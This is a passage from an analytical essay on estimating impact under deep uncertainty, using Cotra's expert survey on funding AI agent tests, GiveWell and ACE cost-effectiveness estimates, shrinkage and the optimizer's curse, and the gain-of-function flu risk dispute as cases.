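Even if all the missing replies were negative, a narrow majority of the 47 would be positive. Counting the four undecided as opponents too gives 22 against, still short of the 24 needed for a majority. The missing replies therefore can't change the answer to Cotra's question, although they could turn a near-consensus into a split.

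These bounds apply only to the people she invited. In the worst case, adding four more opponents would have left 25 supporters among 51 people, just under half. If the people who replied are typical of all 47, it would take far more added opponents to eliminate the majority. Cotra similarly wrote in her email that if 80% of the group voted one way, dissenters would need much more weight to reverse the result. With 25 votes against one, the dissenter's vote would have to count 25 times as much as each supporter's to produce a tie.

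### A vote on the sign leaves out the size

Suppose each of the 25 people in favour expects a benefit of 1 and the one opponent expects a loss of 50. These values are invented, since Cotra did not ask for any. The majority is overwhelmingly positive, but the average of the 26 estimates is

(25 × 1 − 50) / 26 ≈ −0.96.

If the four undecided people count as zero, the average is about −0.83. It is negative whenever the opponent expects a loss of more than 25.

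The average gives weight to the dissenter's view. This is right if the dissenter knows about a danger that the others have overlooked, but if the dissenter is mistaken, it lets one person block a good programme, and the median is the better guide. To choose between them, a funder has to know how large a loss the dissenter expects and why. The real dissenter only leaned negative and is not among the eight people whose answers Cotra published, so readers don't know the size of the expected loss or the reason for it.

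The same problem can arise within a single answer. Cotra defined "no idea" as a probability of about 50%, which suggests that respondents were asked to judge how likely the programme was to do good. Someone who thought it would probably do good could truthfully answer "positive" and still expect a loss on average, if the unlikely bad outcome was bad enough. Many respondents could be in this position when the feared harm is a small contribution to a catastrophe. A protocol in which each expert gives an interval would at least reveal large possible losses.

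### Who was asking

One commenter thought an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, had chosen the 47 specialists herself and could see who gave which answer. Her email also began with "I want to launch", so respondents knew which answer she hoped for. The commenter took no position on the programme itself.

Each of these features could push the result towards approval. A researcher who hopes for a grant has a reason to answer "lean positive" instead of "lean negative", and someone who reads the planner's case just before voting may find it more convincing than an opponent's. The survey offers no way to measure either effect, but the vote counts show how large they would have to be to hide a majority against the programme. Among the 30 who replied, at least 15 of those who did not vote against it would have to be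 hiding their opposition. If all 17 who did not reply were opponents, six hidden opponents among those who did would make a majority of the 47.

Cotra took some precautions. She tried to include academics, lab employees, policy specialists and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and looked for people with independent opinions. She asked respondents to name people or schools of thought she had missed, but nobody did. She published the email she sent them and the full counts, and named only the 17 respondents who agreed to be named. They include Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the paper on the unilateralist's curse, and Paul Christiano, Cotra's husband. She disclosed the marriage and barred ARC Evals, the testing group in Christiano's organisation, from applying.

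These steps make the survey easier to check, but they do not remove the pressure on respondents. An outside organisation could have collected the replies and given Cotra only the totals. It could also have sent half the panel a case against the programme, written by someone like Soares, to see how much the choice of reading changed the vote.

### What the grants did

Cotra split the programme in two after the survey. Open Philanthropy launched the call for agent tests in November 2023 and closed it in July 2024, after awarding $25 million in grants. It closed a smaller call for other studies and forecasts in May 2024, after awarding $2 million, according to its *RFP on studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of systems*. Part of the $2 million went to a panel of experts forecasting AI's capabilities and economic effects.

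The rules excluded projects whose main aim was to build better agents, but grantees could improve an agent incidentally while testing it. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* (2024) objects that two grants, of $1,045,620 and $547,452, went to professors who also develop agents. One of them had co-founded a company whose main product was an open-source agent for writing software. A commenter replied that paying such people for useful work might subsidise their harmful work or distract them from it. The commenter also argued that the grants add little acceleration, because developers who want tests to aim at would probably have found others just as good, whereas the grants' contribution to public understanding of AI is more likely to be something that would not have happened otherwise. The commenter was still mildly sceptical, expecting many such projects to produce disappointing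 tests.

That argument is less reassuring for some grants. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Open Science LLM Research Benchmark* describes a $1.7 million grant for testing how well language models evaluate, replicate and conduct scientific research. Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group* describes a $1,052,500 grant for testing whether agents can speed up AI research. A good test of that ability could give early warning of a dangerous change, but it would also show developers how to bring it about.

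There is some evidence of benefit. By February 2025, government institutes in Britain and the United States had used LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks, and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* (2025), published when the funder was still called Open Philanthropy, cites both as examples of tests the programme had funded. The funder also acknowledged there that the tests were becoming too easy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already matched or beat humans in two of LAB-Bench's five categories, and neither set covered the most dangerous abilities, so the funder asked for harder tests.

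None of these accounts includes an estimate of how much the grants sped up AI. Cotra had expected agents to take two to three years to master the tests she was funding. About a year after the launch, she thought agents were improving on tests of this kind roughly twice as fast as she had guessed. The tests may have contributed to that progress, or it may have happened anyway. Cotra could have asked her 47 specialists to forecast results that anyone could check later, such as how many AI companies would advertise their scores on the new tests within two years. The count would show whose forecasts about the feared mechanism deserved more weight, although a high count would not prove that the tests had sped up AI.

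## Charity cost-effectiveness estimates with wide error

Cotra asked her 47 specialists whether an effect was positive or negative, but not how large it was. Charity evaluators also estimate size, usually as the good done per dollar. Two of them, GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), have worked for years with figures that rest partly on guesses. GiveWell looks for programmes that help the world's poorest people, mostly through health, and ACE evaluates groups that try to reduce animal suffering.

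A cost-effectiveness estimate divides a programme's benefit by its cost. GiveWell estimates that malaria medicine in Borno, Nigeria, costs $6 per child and saves a life for about $3,500. In Togo, the medicine costs $12 per child and saves a life for about $6,500. On these rounded figures, saving one life requires treating about 580 children in Borno and 540 in Togo, so the cost of delivery accounts for nearly all of the difference in cost per life saved.

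Comparisons between medicine and other kinds of help need a common unit. GiveWell (2026) counts doubling the consumption of someone who lives on $2.15 a day as one unit of value. Its benchmark, giving cash to people in poverty, produces about 0.003 units per dollar, or one unit for every $333. Deciding how many units a saved life is worth requires a moral judgement. GiveWell's staff must also judge, often with little information, whether a programme will work as well as it did when researchers studied it.

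### Why ACE stopped publishing estimates, and why it started again

Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) had weaker evidence. From 2014 it modelled each charity's programmes and estimated how many animals they spared per dollar. To model leafleting, for example, its researchers had to assume how much people change their diets after receiving a leaflet, with very little evidence to go on. ACE published a report on leafleting in 2014 and later conceded, in its *Response to a Recent Critique of Our Research*, that it should not have waited until 2017 to update the report.

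The estimates also depended on the choice of unit. ACE at first counted animals spared from industrial farming, so a chicken raised for meat, which lives about 1.5 months, counted as much as a laying hen, which lives about 15.5 months. If the unit is days of suffering, the hen counts about ten times as much. In 2016 ACE expected this change alone to make campaigns aimed at companies look much more cost-effective.

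Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) estimated that its top charities spared 13 to 14 animals per dollar from about a third of a year on a factory farm. Open Philanthropy quoted the figure but said it had little confidence in it. ACE heard from people who had used its results to single out one top charity as the most effective, although it thought the results were too close together for that. ACE worried in *ACE Highlight* that some donors would decide on the figures alone, but it did not report how many did.

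ACE's first remedy was to publish ranges. Its researchers set each end by asking how low or high the true value would have to be to surprise them. They expected the true value to fall outside the range about 10% of the time. ACE would treat it as significant evidence that one charity was better than another if its pessimistic figure was above the other's optimistic figure.

In 2019 Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) stopped using fully quantitative cost-effectiveness models. The models covered only short-term, direct effects, so ACE could not model some charities. The estimates' ranges were too wide to help ACE decide which charities to recommend, yet readers still took the numbers to be more certain than ACE intended. The results also depended more on the type of work a charity did than on how well it did it. ACE replaced the models with written comparisons, but admitted that these could make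 it overconfident too.

Animal Charity Evaluators later tried scores, which its *Recommendation Criteria for Animal Advocacy Charities* presents as a way to make its judgements more transparent and less subjective. By 2024 it was estimating benefit per dollar again, according to its *Highlights from Our 2024 Charity Evaluations AMA*. The new unit is the suffering-adjusted day, roughly a day of intense pain, adjusted for how likely the species is to be sentient and how much it can suffer. According to its *Evaluation Criteria*, which covers 2025, researchers give many inputs a conservative value, a best guess and an optimistic value. If the plausible range for an estimate spans orders of magnitude, they count something simpler, such as the number of animals spared, instead of estimating the suffering averted.

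Simpler counts can be very uncertain too. *ACE's 2025 Cost-Effectiveness Analysis for LIC* (VettedCauses, 2025), a critic's post about the charity Legal Impact for Chickens, quotes a range from 30 to 1,298 animals per dollar, a factor of 43. Part of the uncertainty arises because ACE has to estimate how many years earlier a reform happened because of a charity. In *My answers to Animal Charity Evaluators' questions about cost-effectiveness analyses*, ACE's evaluations manager calls this one of the "most uncertain and guessed parameters". Christiano and his critics disputed the same kind of quantity when they asked how much sooner ChatGPT would bring AGI. If the benefit is proportional to the years gained, guessing ten years instead of two makes the charity look five times as cost-effective.

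Readers have also gone back to ranking charities by the figures. In the comments on *Announcing our 2024 charity recommendations*, one reader argued that ACE should have recommended only Sinergia Animal, because its lower bound, 217, was 1.87 times the upper bound for another recommended charity, 116. Under ACE's 2016 rule, this gap is significant evidence. ACE thought it reasonable to support both charities, and noted that its analysis of Sinergia covered a smaller share of the charity's work. The same reader estimated that one of Sinergia's other programmes was about a thousandth as cost-effective as its campaigns against cages, so a donor who relied on the figure of 217 could end up paying for the weaker programme.

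### Karnofsky's case for a prior

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later joined Anthropic, argued in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) that donors should not treat rough cost-effectiveness estimates as expected values. He was criticizing people who ranked charities by such estimates and defended the practice by saying the estimates were as likely to be too low as too high.

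He compared a new restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with an older one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more. The website BeerAdvocate builds this caution into its scores by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. With this formula, three 5-star reviews give a score of

(3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13 ≈ 3.97,

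while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give about 4.70.

The imaginary reviews act as a *prior*, which is what someone believes about a quantity before seeing the new estimate. Charities have no count of reviews, so Karnofsky used the size of the likely error instead. Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for him. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the estimate x has a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. The new expected value, called the posterior mean, is the average of prior and estimate, each weighted by one over its variance:

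posterior mean = (μ/σ² + x/s²) / (1/σ² + 1/s²).

Take a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of 10. If the error also has a standard deviation of 1, the two weights are equal and the posterior mean is 5. If the error has a standard deviation of 10, the estimate gets a hundredth of the prior's weight and the posterior mean is

(10/100) / (1 + 1/100) ≈ 0.1.

Statisticians call this pull towards the prior *shrinkage*. Both estimates are unbiased and start at 10, but after shrinkage one is fifty times as large as the other.

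The formula also limits how much an extravagant claim can raise the estimate. If someone claims that an action has a value of X and the error is as large as X itself, the posterior mean is X/(X² + 1). That is 0.5 when X is 1 and about 0.001 when X is 1,000, so beyond a certain point a bigger claim produces a lower estimate. Assuming a 99.99% chance that such a claim is worthless, which some donors thought was cautious, does not have this effect, because the expected value is then 0.0001X, which grows without limit as X grows.

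Karnofsky gave more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. In the example with an error of 10, averaging 25 independent estimates that all come to 10 would cut the error to 2 and raise the posterior mean from 0.1 to 2. If the 25 estimates were all copies of one guess, the error would still be 10.

### The optimizer's curse

A rough estimate is even less reliable if someone picked it for being the highest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is because choosing the highest estimate favours overestimated options as well as good ones.

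Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that when estimates are unbiased and we choose the option with the highest estimate, its overestimate averages zero or more. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

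If three options are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with the same standard deviation, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high. With ten options, it is 1.54 standard deviations too high. If a donor compares ten equally good charities and the errors have a standard deviation of 2 lives saved per $10,000, the highest estimate will be too high by about 3 lives per $10,000 on average.

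Real differences between the options reduce the problem, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, they reported an average disappointment of 0.22. Their correction (Smith and Winkler 2007) raised this to 0.54, after a reader's query led them to an error in their simulation. The chooser still picks the best of these options 73% of the time. Errors that all the options share also cause less trouble, because they raise or lower every estimate together and don't change the ranking.

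The optimizer's curse affects informal comparisons as well as explicit calculations. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that a donor who informally compares several groups and funds the most promising one is also choosing among uncertain estimates. The same is true of a job-seeker who compares AI organisations by how much good each seems to do.

Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking each estimate towards a prior and then choosing the option with the highest posterior mean. If the prior and the error sizes are right, the expected disappointment disappears. Rougher estimates shrink more, so an option can no longer rank first just because nobody has examined it closely.

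### Disputes about the prior

Ben-Haim asks where these probability distributions should come from. Karnofsky conceded that he did not know the right prior for a charity. A deworming charity could be compared with other deworming charities, with all health charities or with everything people do to help others, and nobody knew the average for any of these groups. Even BeerAdvocate gave no reason for adding ten imaginary reviews rather than one or a hundred. Karnofsky believed that it had once added more and that its rankings changed dramatically when it cut the number.

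David Barry, commenting on GiveWell's post, showed how much the assumed spread in charities' cost-effectiveness matters. He started from an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that it described a charity in the top 5%. The typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if they differ by a factor of ten. Barry thought the assumed spread might explain why GiveWell rejected charities that a rival evaluator recommended.

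Karnofsky answered that leaving out the prior is also a judgement. Someone who takes an estimate of 10 literally acts as if they know nothing about what actions usually achieve, though everyone has some experience of that. He preferred to state his prior as an intuition and let others challenge it, because a formula would omit most of what he knew. But he admitted that people can use intuition as an excuse to believe what they want.

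ACE disagreed with him about intuition, and its researchers refused to discount a result because it felt too optimistic, since nobody has everyday experience of how many animals a dollar can spare. They preferred to adjust inputs they had better intuitions or evidence about. This seems the sounder approach for estimating an AI lab's effect on catastrophic risk, since no one has seen enough labs to have a reliable intuition about the answer.

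With many comparable cases, hierarchical Bayesian analysis can estimate the prior from the whole group. For example, if the estimates for a hundred charities have a variance of 5 and errors account for 4 of it, the true values have a variance of about 1. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes two similar papers that used this method, one of them by Smith and Winkler. There are too few frontier AI labs to estimate a prior this way.

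Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded the donor group Giving What We Can, agreed that estimates need shrinking but objected to using a normal prior, which treats very large effects as practically impossible. Some health programmes do harm, while others save more money than they cost, so their benefit per dollar has no upper limit. Karnofsky replied that normal or lognormal distributions were a more reasonable approximation than Ord thought, and that most of his own argument did not depend on them.

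A made-up prior shows when the objection matters. Suppose 99% of projects have a value of 0 and 1% have a value of 10. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is almost exactly 1, both similar to those of the normal prior above, but large effects sometimes occur. The table gives the posterior mean for an estimate of 10.

| Standard deviation of the error | Normal prior | Prior with rare large effects |
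|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Karnofsky is right about very rough estimates, which lose nearly all their value under either prior. Ord's objection is strong for moderately good estimates. With an error of 3, an evaluator using the normal prior would dismiss a project that is more likely than not one of the rare successes.

Another limitation is that a prior centred on zero never changes the sign of an estimate. The estimate of +10 with an error of 10 shrinks to +0.1 but stays positive, although the chance that the true value is negative rises from 16% to 46%. A prior centred on −1 would turn the same estimate into −0.89, so two people who disagree about whether AI companies usually do harm can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. A lognormal prior would be even less suitable, because it can't represent harm at all.

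Shrinking benefits and harms separately can change the sign of the net impact, even if both priors are centred on zero. Suppose an analyst puts a lab's benefits at 8 with an error of 3, and its harms at 5 with an error of 1. The unadjusted net impact is +3. If both priors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the benefits shrink to 0.8 and the harms to 2.5, for a net impact of −1.7. Shrinking only the total would give +0.5, because that method doesn't account for which part has the better evidence. An analyst who trusted the evidence of benefits more than the evidence of harms would get a positive result either way.

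### How GiveWell handles uncertainty now

GiveWell never used Karnofsky's formula routinely. Amodei wrote in the comments that he had meant the mathematics to show that estimates taken literally mislead, and that using it for precise calculations would be much harder. He also warned that people are tempted to forget the caveats once they write down numbers. Later in 2011, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reported major problems in one of the most prominent sources of cost-effectiveness estimates for aid.

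GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness estimates "extremely rough" and warns readers not to take them literally, but they are still the most important single input into its grants. It uses them mainly to decide whether a programme meets a minimum, which in May 2026 was six times GiveWell's cash benchmark. When programmes have similar estimates, it relies heavily on other evidence, such as an organisation's track record.

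A fixed minimum does not remove the optimizer's curse. If a programme is really five times as good as the benchmark and its estimate has a standard error of two, the estimate will still exceed a minimum of six about 31% of the time. In 2022, GiveWell offered prizes for critiques of its work, and Noah Haber's entry, which won one of the top prizes, made a related criticism. He argued that selecting programmes by best guess favours those with uncertain estimates, and urged GiveWell to model the uncertainty in all the inputs together.

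GiveWell has since added ranges to its main reports, giving a 25th and a 75th percentile for important inputs and showing how the programme's cost-effectiveness would change at each. This sensitivity analysis helps readers find the guesses that matter most, but changing one input at a time understates the total uncertainty. If a calculation multiplies five inputs and each is 50% too high, the result is about 7.6 times the true value.

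GiveWell's estimates can also be too low. For years its benchmark was the main cash programme of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives money to poor households. GiveWell then concluded from new research that the programme was three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought. In November 2025 it replaced this benchmark with one defined by the value of the extra consumption alone, which kept its other ratings comparable. Even at the new estimate, the programme falls short of the minimum of six.

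## Expected deaths from pandemic-flu research

In 2014 and 2015, scientists used the same accident records to estimate how likely a laboratory was to start an influenza pandemic, and their estimates differed by a factor of about 40 million. By comparison, new research led GiveWell to raise one of its estimates three- or fourfold.

The disputed research makes influenza viruses spread more easily between mammals. Its supporters hope it will help them recognise dangerous natural strains early, but an escaped virus could cause the kind of pandemic they want to prevent. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for such work on influenza and on the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS. Marc Lipsitch of Harvard and Thomas Inglesby of the UPMC Center for Health Security supported the pause. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam who does this research, wanted the work to restart.

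### How Lipsitch and Inglesby reached 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the deaths to expect from one laboratory working for one year:

expected deaths = chance of an infection × chance that it spreads worldwide × deaths in a pandemic.

US records for 2004 to 2010 show four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% per laboratory-year. In simple models, one infected worker has a 5% to 60% chance of starting a global outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

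Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the virus would kill between 1% and 60% of the people it infected, with the top figure taken from recorded human cases of H5N1 bird flu. For a population of 7 billion, the range is

0.24 × 7 billion × 0.01 ≈ 17 million deaths

to

0.38 × 7 billion × 0.6 ≈ 1.6 billion deaths.

The paper itself gives 2 million and 1.4 billion. The 2 million looks like a mistake, because 0.01% of 2 million is 200, while 0.01% of 17 million is 1,700, close to the published 2,000. At the upper end, 0.1% of 1.4 billion is 1.4 million, as published. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the dispute, repeats the 2 million in a quotation, next to the 2,000 that is inconsistent with it.

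A second set of records, from a US government institute, shows three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. From that rate, the authors calculated between 10,000 and over 10 million expected deaths per worker-year. They called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it might be too high, such as better containment in the laboratories that do this work. It might also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, which lowers the calculated infection rate.

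### How Fouchier reached once in 33 billion years

Fouchier objected that these averages ignored the precautions in his own laboratory. Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, began with the same US records but counted workers, who had accumulated about 70,000 person-years. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he put the chance of a viral infection below 1 in 70,000 per worker-year. He then reduced it three times:

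1/70,000 × 0.1 × 0.35 × 0.2 ≈ 1 in 10 million.

The 0.1 accounts for airtight cabinets, training and a rule that people handle animals in pairs. Fouchier said nobody knew how much these measures helped, and he assumed they cut the risk at least tenfold. The 0.35 accounts for a vaccine that prevents 65% of infections, and the 0.2 accounts for a drug that prevents 80% if workers take it promptly after exposure.

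For the chance of spread, he started from the same 5% to 60%. He divided it by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker should give off less virus, by another 100 because quarantine would cut the worker's contacts from about 100 people to at most one, and by 2 because the viruses had adapted to ferrets, not humans. That leaves a chance of 2.5 to 30 in a million.

Multiplying the probability of infection by the probability of spread gives at most 3 in a trillion per worker-year. For a laboratory with ten workers, that is 3 in 100 billion per year, or once in 33 billion years. Fouchier did not calculate expected deaths, and he thought the assumed pandemic was unrealistically severe. Even if such a pandemic killed 1.6 billion people, his probability would imply only about 0.05 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

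### Where the factor of 40 million comes from

The table puts both calculations in terms of one laboratory-year. The last column shows how many times lower each step makes Fouchier's result.

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections in the US records | 4, from any pathogen | Under 1, viruses only | 4 |
| People with access to the laboratory | 34 on average | 10 | 3.4 |
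| Equipment and training | No adjustment | ÷ 10 | 10 |
| Vaccine prevents infection | No adjustment | × 0.35 | 2.9 |
| Drug prevents infection | No adjustment | × 0.2 | 5 |
| Infected worker gives off less virus | No adjustment | ÷ 100 | 100 |
| Quarantine | No adjustment | ÷ 100 | 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets | No adjustment | ÷ 2 | 2 |
| Chance of an outbreak | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2.5 to 30 in a trillion | About 40 million |

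Different readings of the accident records explain only a factor of 14. The remaining factor of nearly 3 million comes from adjustments that only one side made. Lipsitch and Inglesby treated the laboratory as an average one, whereas Fouchier treated it as a series of barriers. They therefore disagree mostly about the structure of the model, and better estimates of the inputs they share would hardly narrow the gap. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range covers only the uncertainty within their own model, even though its highest estimate is 700 times its lowest.

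Even the first row is open to challenge. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, applied a standard rule for events that have not happened yet, which sets the upper limit on their rate at 3 divided by the number of observations. With no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the rate could be as high as 3/2,044, or 0.15% per laboratory-year. That is three times Fouchier's limit and not far below the 0.2% he rejected.

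Fouchier also pointed to a decade of transmission studies without a recorded infection. That is weak evidence too, because if ten laboratories had each worked for ten years at a 0.2% annual risk of infection, the chance of no infections would still be 82%.

### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the safeguards is valid only if each one works as well as assumed when the others have failed. Take the drug, which cuts the risk fivefold, and quarantine, which cuts it a hundredfold. Together they should cut it 500-fold, but both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If 10% of exposures go unnoticed, the fraction of the risk that remains is

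0.9 × 1/500 + 0.1 ≈ 0.10,

so the two measures together reduce the risk only tenfold. If half of exposures go unnoticed, they reduce it by half. A stricter quarantine would then add almost nothing, because it would still start only after someone had noticed.

Fouchier thought that electronic monitoring and inspections made unnoticed exposures unlikely. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited a review in which most laboratory infections had no identified cause.

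Some accidents bypass every safeguard at once. In three incidents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed in 2014, staff moved dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless or uncontaminated. The people who received it had no reason to take special precautions. Suppose that 1% of infections happen this way and that the rest of Fouchier's chain is right. With his highest figure for spread, the chance of an outbreak becomes

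10/70,000 × 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 4 in 10 million

per laboratory-year, or once in 2.3 million years. That still sounds negligible, but it is about 14,000 times his own figure. If the outbreak killed 1.6 billion people, it would amount to nearly 700 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

Fouchier's chain may also count some protection twice. Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that many workers in the historical records had vaccines and prompt treatment, so the recorded infection rate partly reflects those protections. A vaccinated worker who catches the virus is also someone the vaccine has already failed to protect, and Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that drugs and vaccination would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not a hundred times.

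An AI developer could make the same mistake by multiplying the failure rates of its safeguards. If four safeguards each stop 99% of attempts at misuse, multiplying gives one success in 100 million attempts. The true rate could be far higher if a trick that defeats one safeguard tends to defeat the others.

### Allowing for a wrong model

Lipsitch and Inglesby borrowed another objection from Toby Ord and colleagues. When a model gives an extremely low probability, the chance that the model is wrong can matter more than the answer it gives. If P is the model's answer, q the chance that it is badly wrong and P′ the risk in that case, then

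risk = (1 − q) × P + q × P′.

Someone who gives Fouchier's model a 99% chance of being right, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's the other 1%, should expect about 1% of the deaths Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated, or 20 to 14,000 per laboratory-year. Fouchier's own estimate adds almost nothing to that total, so changing it from 33 billion years to 33 trillion would not noticeably change the result.

The same formula also lowers the critics' estimate of expected deaths, in proportion to how much a reader trusts Fouchier's account of his laboratory, so their figure has less authority than it may seem to have. But a reader would have to be 99.9% sure of his account to cut the estimate a thousandfold.

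Combining the estimates does not settle the matter either, because the result depends on the averaging method. The ordinary average of the two highest estimates, 0.1% and 3 in 100 billion, is 0.05%, or one pandemic in 2,000 laboratory-years. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two numbers and takes the square root, gives one in about 6 million laboratory-years, a rate about 3,000 times lower.

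The people best placed to correct the averages also had a stake in the result. Fouchier knew his laboratory's procedures in detail, but he received grants for this research and declared a patent on a related technique. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted assessors with no clear personal stake in the outcome, but Lipsitch was not neutral by then either. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dangerous pathogen research should be stopped for good*, he called in January 2015 for an end to the research altogether.

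### Benefits without numbers

Fouchier argued that the next pandemic is much more likely to come from nature, since natural influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years. That rate, about 3.3% a year, is at least 33 times the risk that even his critics assigned to one laboratory. But natural pandemics affect a laboratory's net impact only to the extent that its work prevents them or makes them less deadly. If natural and accidental pandemics are equally deadly, then to offset a 0.1% annual risk, a laboratory has to avert about 3% of a year's expected harm from natural pandemics for each year it operates. At a risk of 0.01%, it has to avert about 0.3%.

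Nobody in the exchange estimated that reduction. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued in 2014 that the disputed experiments should be compared with other uses of the same money, such as surveillance or other influenza research. They accepted that the experiments might have unforeseen benefits, but said the alternatives might too.

They also noticed that some assumptions affect both the risk and the benefit. Fouchier thought that viruses adapted to ferrets would spread less well among humans. If only a quarter of the laboratory strains were dangerous to people, the risk would fall by three-quarters. But health officials who used those strains to spot threats in nature would then be misled at least three times out of four. An analyst who lowers the estimate of the risk for this reason has to lower the estimate of the benefit as well.

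The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the research's risks and benefits. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, presented the results to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which was advising the government. Gryphon modelled how accidents breach containment, whether an infection then causes a local outbreak and whether that outbreak becomes a pandemic. It found that only a small minority of accidents with the most contagious influenza viruses would cause even a local outbreak.

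Gryphon reported how much the modified viruses changed the risk relative to natural ones, rather than how many pandemics to expect. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, attributed this to missing data. Deliberate misuse was even harder to quantify, so Gryphon calculated how often a covert release would have to happen to pose as much risk as accidents. The result was only once every 50 to 200 years, and Gryphon judged from past cases that misuse and accidents deserved equal consideration.

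It assessed benefits differently. Its staff collected the published arguments for and against the research, asked the people who made them to explain them, and interviewed scientists. They then gave their verdicts in words. For example, they judged some coronavirus work "critical" for developing treatments, but found that alternative methods could also provide the benefits of other work. Many of the people who could judge these benefits did the research themselves.

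Casagrande was right to compare the research with its alternatives, as a counterfactual estimate requires, but without a number for the benefits, the harms could not be subtracted from them. A supporter can assume that a "critical" benefit outweighs any small risk, while an opponent can count it as zero. Gryphon could have worked backwards here too, by calculating how many lives the research would have to save to offset the added risk and asking specialists whether that was plausible.

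*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses Gryphon's risk work to estimate a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance that an accident with this research in the United States causes a pandemic. It doubles that figure to include deliberate misuse, because Gryphon had found the two risks about equally serious, and multiplies by four to include research abroad, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. Even the US figure for accidents is hard to reconcile with Fouchier's. A hundred laboratories as safe as he believed his to be would have a combined risk of 3 in a billion a year, nearly 7,000 times lower than the bottom of the US range.

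### From a pause to a ban

Neither number determined US policy. The White House issued guidance on reviewing such proposals in early 2017, and NIH lifted the funding pause that December, allowing funders to support the research again after case-by-case review.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension. In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The ban covers work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, if the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the ban and reads it as covering experiments like Fouchier's. The definition sets no minimum probability for those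 consequences, so "could" might apply to a risk of one in a thousand or one in 33 billion.

Research that could produce one of these outcomes can still receive funding if it neither aims to do so nor has a substantial risk of doing so. The scientists and their institution must first write a risk-benefit assessment for an independent review body, which should normally respond within 90 days. Like Gryphon, the reviewers will probably have to weigh partly quantified risks against descriptions of possible benefits. Agencies have 180 days from 20 July 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and the review system are in place. The policy does not ban privately funded research, because such a ban would require a new law.

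虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, says that Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter rules, thought the policy could turn out too lax or too strict in practice. It also notes that the 2025 order had halted 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), specialists warn that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. This possible loss of preparedness, like the benefits in Gryphon's assessment, is not quantified.

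A separate NIH (2026) proposal may lead to better accident data. NIH wants the institutions it funds to report confirmed and potential laboratory infections in all research with biological hazards, not only work with genetically modified material. It is taking comments until 19 October 2026. Lipsitch and Inglesby asked in 2015 for accident counts broken down by safety level. To turn those counts into rates, analysts would also need to know how many laboratories work at each level and for how long.

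## Expert estimates of AI-enabled cybercrime

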